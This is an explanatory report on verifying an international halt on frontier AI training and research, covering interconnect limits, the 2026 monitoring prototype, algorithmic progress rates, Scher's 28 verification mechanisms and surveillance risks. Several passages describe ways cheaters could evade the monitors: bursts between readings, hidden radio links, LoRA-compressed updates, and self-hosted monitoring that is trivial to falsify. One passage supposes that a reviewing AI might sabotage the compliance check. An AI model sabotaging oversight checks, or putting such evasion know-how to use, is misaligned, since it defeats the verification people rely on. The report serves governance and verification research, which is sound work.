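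Their example uses Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, and pods of 128 H100s. In ordinary training, each pod has its own copy of the model and works on different data. After each step it sends out its gradients, the numbers used to adjust the weights, and receives the average across all pods. During inference, only tokens (words or pieces of words) have to enter and leave a pod. The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one. The calculation for one pod is:

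- Gradients per step: 405 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 810 GB
- Time per step: 131,072 tokens × 6 × 405 billion FLOP ÷ (128 × 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second) ≈ 6.2 seconds
- Training traffic: 810 GB ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 GB a second in each direction
- Inference traffic: 40,000 tokens a second × 17 bits ≈ 85 KB a second

Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic as inference, but distributed training needs much less than ordinary training. Based on published experiments, Scher and Thiergart assume that pods could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them to a hundredth of their size, which reduces the traffic to 13.1 MB a second. They suggest a limit of 125 KB (1 megabit) a second, which is enough for inference but would make even distributed training about 100 times slower.

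The remaining gap between training and inference is a factor of about 150. Another hundredfold improvement in distributed training would close most of it, although compressing the tokens could restore some of it. A developer could also split a single model across pods, each handling a few layers, and send intermediate results between them instead of gradients. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the limit would hold such a run to about 1,250 tokens a second even with hundredfold compression, which is around 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

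Loading Llama into a pod at 125 KB a second would take about 75 days, so the pods would need scheduled high-speed windows, perhaps every 48 hours. A cheater could exchange gradients during these windows, but at 6.2 seconds a step, the copies would train separately for about 28,000 steps between exchanges. In the experiments behind the estimate, copies trained separately for at most 500 steps. Inspectors would also need to look for hidden radio links, because a connection as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for distributed training. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

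A more serious problem is that the limit doesn't prevent training inside a pod. A pod of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in three to eight months, depending on the precision of its arithmetic. The pod size dates from 2024, a year before the draft agreement set its threshold at 10^24 FLOP. To enforce the treaty, inspectors would need smaller pods, which make inference less efficient, or another way to detect long training runs.

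### The July 2026 test

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea under Scher's supervision. They measured the traffic between two servers, each with two A100s, the generation before the H100. Training produced 2 to 3 GB a second, while text inference averaged about 10 KB a second. Image generation peaked at around 700 KB a second, and video generation also stayed below their proposed limit of 1 MB a second. Apart from training, only loading the model exceeded the limit.

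They also tried DiLoCo, a distributed-training method in which two nodes each trained alone for 500 steps before exchanging results. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 MB a second, which the monitor easily detected. The monitor took readings only every 15 seconds, so someone cheating could have sent data between readings. A second alarm, triggered by more than 2 GB of traffic in an hour, was meant to catch this.

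The test's limit of 1 MB a second is eight times the 2024 limit, which image generation on this tiny cluster would have exceeded. A pod of 128 chips would presumably send far more images. Under the new limit, the distributed run in the 2024 calculation would be about 13 times slower than normal, instead of 100 times. The test shows that generating images takes much less traffic than ordinary training, but a limit high enough for a busy image service might not stop the best distributed training.

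The prototype also used only four chips, far fewer than a data center has, and its models were small enough to fit on one or two of them. The monitoring software ran on the monitored party's own machines, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin say makes it trivial to falsify. They point to a separate prototype by Amodo that limits traffic with dedicated network processors. They left for future work whether the limits would stop reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference.

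### How soon the methods could be ready

The table compares the 2024 estimates of how long each method would take to develop with the progress since then.

| Method | Estimate in 2024 | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running declared work | 1 to 5 years | Proposed designs |
| Power signatures | Under 2 years | Test on one chip |
| Interconnect limits | Under 1 or 2 years | Prototype on four chips |
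| FlexHEG | 2 to 5 years | No major advance known by November 2025 |

Scher and Thiergart give both figures for interconnect limits, the shorter in a summary table and the longer in their detailed discussion. Nearly all of these estimates assume a serious effort, but a few researchers have done the experiments so far, using borrowed or rented chips.

Baker and colleagues are similarly cautious. They describe six largely independent ways of checking compliance: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and espionage. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence, but that cheats could probably get around the technical ones until much more research is done. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work. Their analysis covers projects that use thousands of chips for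 months, while the draft agreement calls for monitoring clusters of more than 16 chips, which is much harder.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues including Scher, gives a clearer timetable. They judged that governments couldn't yet verify compliance with rules on data-center computing but could after five years of serious effort. They favor devices outside the chips, which might take as little as several months to design, build and install, over new security features inside them, which would take several years. The devices would record coded summaries of network traffic, and a neutral data center would use these to check the operator's data without revealing it to either side. The researchers deliberately assumed that distributed training would work almost as well as centralized training and that algorithms would improve quickly.

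Much of the delay comes from wanting to keep code and weights secret. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections and access to code can often replace missing technology. Two governments frightened enough to let foreign inspectors read their code could begin checking much sooner than if they insisted on revealing nothing.

### Inference and reinforcement learning

The draft agreement limits models by the size of their training runs, but training size predicts ability less well as developers rely more on inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favor what worked. The attempts are ordinary inference, and they can use most of the computing. Developers can also use inference to write training data for another model. A finished model can often solve harder problems without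 further training if it uses more computing on each one.

If inspectors count only the computing that updates the weights, a developer can do most of the work outside the limit. If they also count the inference that feeds the training, they have to distinguish it from inference for customers. Power readings don't help much, because the same model draws much the same power whatever question it is answering.

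Reinforcement learning could also weaken interconnect limits. Pods could work on problems separately and send their attempts, as text, to one pod that updates the weights. Sending back a full set of new weights would be very slow, but LoRA could make the update much smaller. At 125 KB a second, an update to one thousandth of Llama's weights would take less than two hours to send. Sarbakysh and Moskvin want researchers to find out whether such training methods could produce large gains in ability under the limits. This matters more than repeating their test on better hardware, because if the gains are possible, they would undermine interconnect limits however well the equipment worked.

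Scher and Thiergart describe ways to extend an agreement to inference. One option is to make the pods so small that they can't run the largest models efficiently. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, doesn't fit on eight H100s at 16-bit precision. Another is to keep a model's weights inside a few closely guarded data centers, so that inspectors know where every copy is running and can check its use. Neither would work for a model that runs well on consumer hardware and whose weights are already public.

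## Verifying limits on AI research

The draft's limits on chips weaken as training methods improve. If computing needs fall threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^22 in about four years. At the sixtyfold rate, that would take little more than one:

- log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years
- log 100 ÷ log 60 ≈ 1.1 years

Anyone with 16 unmonitored H100s can complete a 10^22 FLOP training run in one to three weeks, so a halt that restricted only chips would gradually lose its effect.

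### How fast methods improve

The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The sixtyfold rate comes from the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from later stages of training. For each score on an index that averages ten benchmarks, its author found the models that had reached it with the least computing so far and measured how quickly that minimum fell.

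This is a rate of catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed for an ability falls once some model has it. Part of the gain comes from training new models on the output of stronger ones. The results range from a twofold fall per year at one score to about 30,000-fold at another. The average, using weights the author chose, is about 60, and the median is 16. The author's overall estimate is 20, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. In the comments on the full post, one reader called the method unreliable but agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up. At 20, the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 would take a year and a half.

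A covert project trying to surpass every existing model would have no stronger model to learn from, so it probably couldn't progress at the catch-up rate. That rate is more relevant to abilities that AI already has. If today's best models can do much of AI research, the rate could help estimate how soon somebody could train a similar model on a small cluster.

Small clusters also appear to benefit less from new methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. For small training runs, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help more as models grow, above all the switch to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage over an older design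 grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they required better performance. Their models had fewer than 30 million weights, so their conclusions about large models are extrapolations.

If they are right, a cap on training size also limits how much better methods can help. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that researchers found methods suited to large scale because they were working at large scale. Under a halt, anyone still doing this research would have good reason to look for methods that work well on a few chips.

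### What the draft prohibits

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on methods for training across scattered sites, since these would make violations harder to detect. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. A division of the Coalition Technical Body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Members may not fund, host, teach or publish banned research, and each must punish people who do it.

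Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate. Another such discovery could come with little warning. An approach other than deep learning, the basis of current AI, might need so little computing that tracking chips would hardly matter.

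Governments have restricted research before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thinks of it. In his 2025 talk, Scher acknowledged that a default ban on research would raise First Amendment problems, and that the courts have never settled whether the nuclear rule is constitutional. Governments can also pay researchers to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

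### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how governments could check compliance with a ban on frontier AI research, but leaves open exactly which research the ban should cover. He considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with tight security and hidden data centers. An established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might break the rules, though such companies generally obey the law and inspectors know where they are. Academics and small groups might continue the research out of conviction, but would probably make slow progress unless they found a new approach.

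He lists 28 mechanisms in four groups and ranks those in each group by an informal judgment of costs and benefits.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organizations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, signed statements by employees |
| Monitored chips | 5 | Review of training runs, inference monitoring, lists of approved models |
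| Non-proliferation | 3 | Preventing the spread of AI that can do AI research |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against covert projects. People inside a secret project may fear ASI themselves, and the draft would cancel their nondisclosure agreements and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher suggests adding strong incentives, citing the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The comparison is imperfect because somebody who exposes a secret state project is accusing a government, which can choose loyal staff and threaten their relatives. The drafters note that states may see rewards as paying their citizens to defect.

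Intelligence agencies would watch known researchers, intercept communications and search financial records for signs of hiring or chip rentals. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allow each side to monitor the other by such means and forbid interference. The International Atomic Energy Agency also searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. But AI research is harder to detect than a weapons program, because its only conspicuous physical inputs are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few chips. Agencies can also wrongly conclude that a program exists, as American and British intelligence did about Iraq before the 2003 invasion.

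A tip still needs confirmation, which inspectors with a warrant might find in the notes, code and experiment records that researchers usually keep. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

For declared organizations, Scher's first choice is automated code review. An AI would read all of a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to inspectors, such as a new training algorithm. Programmers already use similar tools to look for bugs. Inspectors would have to make sure that the company submitted everything, and that the reviewing AI was competent, hard to trick and not sabotaging the check. Human auditors could help confirm that nothing was left out. As a precedent, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident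 inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

Inference monitoring would similarly use software to scan users' requests to an AI model, its answers and the tools it uses for banned research. Many AI companies already scan for other prohibited uses. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to these scans, but hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the scans cover everything. Users or models could also disguise the work, and anyone with an unmonitored cluster could avoid the scans.

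Scher also thinks highly of checking training runs for new methods. A covert group might develop a better algorithm on hidden chips and then need a large, declared cluster to make full use of it. Inspectors would compare the code of any run above 10^22 FLOP with the draft's list of approved techniques, probably using automated tools, and an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of banned research. This is the most convincing of his leading proposals because inspectors don't have to find the researchers to stop them from using the largest clusters.

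The review can't stop a group from using its discovery on hidden chips, and it might miss improvements in training data. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Scher proposes a separate review of training data, but the technology to confirm which data a developer used isn't ready, and he expects rules about data improvements to be hard to write.

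### What researchers can do with a few chips

Scher considers secret data centers the most difficult challenge. Even small ones can be useful for research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated that a limit of 8 H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. The draft lets people keep 16 without monitoring. Barnett could identify the hardware behind 23 of the innovations, and by his figures 15 of those, including the Transformer, used less computing power than 16 H100s. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, 16 H100s could repeat all the training in the original Transformer paper in under two hours.

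Barnett's figures leave out unpublished failed experiments, innovations that companies kept secret, and much of the later work of testing ideas on larger models. The amount of hardware used to develop new methods has roughly doubled each year, and if that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. But researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully.

The main reason to think a small cluster isn't enough is the need to test ideas at scale. Scher cites the Google researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who say that many ideas work in small experiments and then scale poorly. Scaling laws, which developers use to choose a model's size and the amount of training data, are a good example. As Gundlach and colleagues recount, an influential 2020 paper recommended too little data, partly because its experiments were too small. The 2022 work that corrected it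 took about 10^23 FLOP by Barnett's count, which would take 16 H100s about six months but 1,000 of them only three days. The need to test at scale would therefore hold back a rogue academic much more than a government with a few thousand hidden chips.

A covert project also needs people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. A broader count gives tens of thousands, still few enough for governments to track many of them. Most would probably stop if the work became illegal, and so would their investors. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its previous level, though he calls this speculative.

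If progress slowed in proportion, even the 10 percent figure would make a large difference. A threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 12 percent, and the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would take about 42 years. If the starting rate were sixtyfold, it would take about 11 years. Rahman's assumption of 50 percent software progress a year under a treaty also gives about 11 years. But progress might not slow that much, because a government could recruit some of the best researchers, who would presumably start with the most promising ideas.

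### When AI does the research

All of these estimates assume that people do the research. The threat of prison doesn't deter AI systems, and anyone with the chips can make more copies of them. Scher writes that a covert project now needs both experts and computing power, but that once AI is good enough at research, it will need only computing power. No well-known scientist would have to leave a job, and few people would know about the project. Whistleblowers, interviews and the tracking of researchers would all become less useful, although these are some of the methods governments could introduce soonest. This is partly offset because there are fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems closely than to monitoring people.

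It is uncertain how many chips such a project would need. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from leading developers to compare two models of AI research. In one, extra labor can easily replace computing, so many AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labor achieves almost nothing unless computing grows with it. Chip tracking would still be a strong defense under the second model but not the first, and their data are too limited to determine which model is right.

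Scher would prefer that AI capable of AI research never existed. One proposal is to limit programming code to 5 percent of a new model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. But no test can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, and the rule would not cover models that already exist. Companies could guard their weights better, though Scher doubts their security would withstand a well-resourced state.

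This makes the timing of an agreement crucial. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that their proposed agreement would be "technically sufficient" if governments implemented it then, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research, though people still played an important part. Scher now expects AI to be doing a substantial share, perhaps all, of the research by the time any agreement takes effect.

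The 2025 claim therefore no longer seems safe to make about the draft as written, which mainly restricts training. Governments would now probably need to monitor inference on nearly every relevant cluster, including many with fewer than 16 H100s, and nobody knows how to find all of those small clusters. The draft might still be enough if large experiments remain the bottleneck, but that is much less reassuring than the 2025 claim.

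### Surveillance and repression

Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, governments could use these mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The mechanisms include monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detectors, sting operations, review of research before publication, and inference monitoring, which scans what people say to their AI models. He considers whistleblower programs among the least dangerous in this respect, and suggests that automated reviews pass material to a person only when necessary.

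Scher and colleagues reply that continuing to build ASI carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a company managed to align it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from keeping that power permanently. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. As safeguards, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control.

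This is a good reason to prefer a halt to a race, if those are the only choices. It is a weaker defense of the powers in the draft, because a government could abuse them even if the halt prevented ASI. Multilateral control would help stop one country from using inspections to spy on another, but neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to protect the other's dissidents. The draft leaves punishment to each country's own authorities, and a halt could last for decades. Without a precise definition of banned research, a government could also prosecute a troublesome scientist for work that has nothing to do with ASI. A narrow definition would reduce that danger but make it easier for a covert project to pass off its research as legal.
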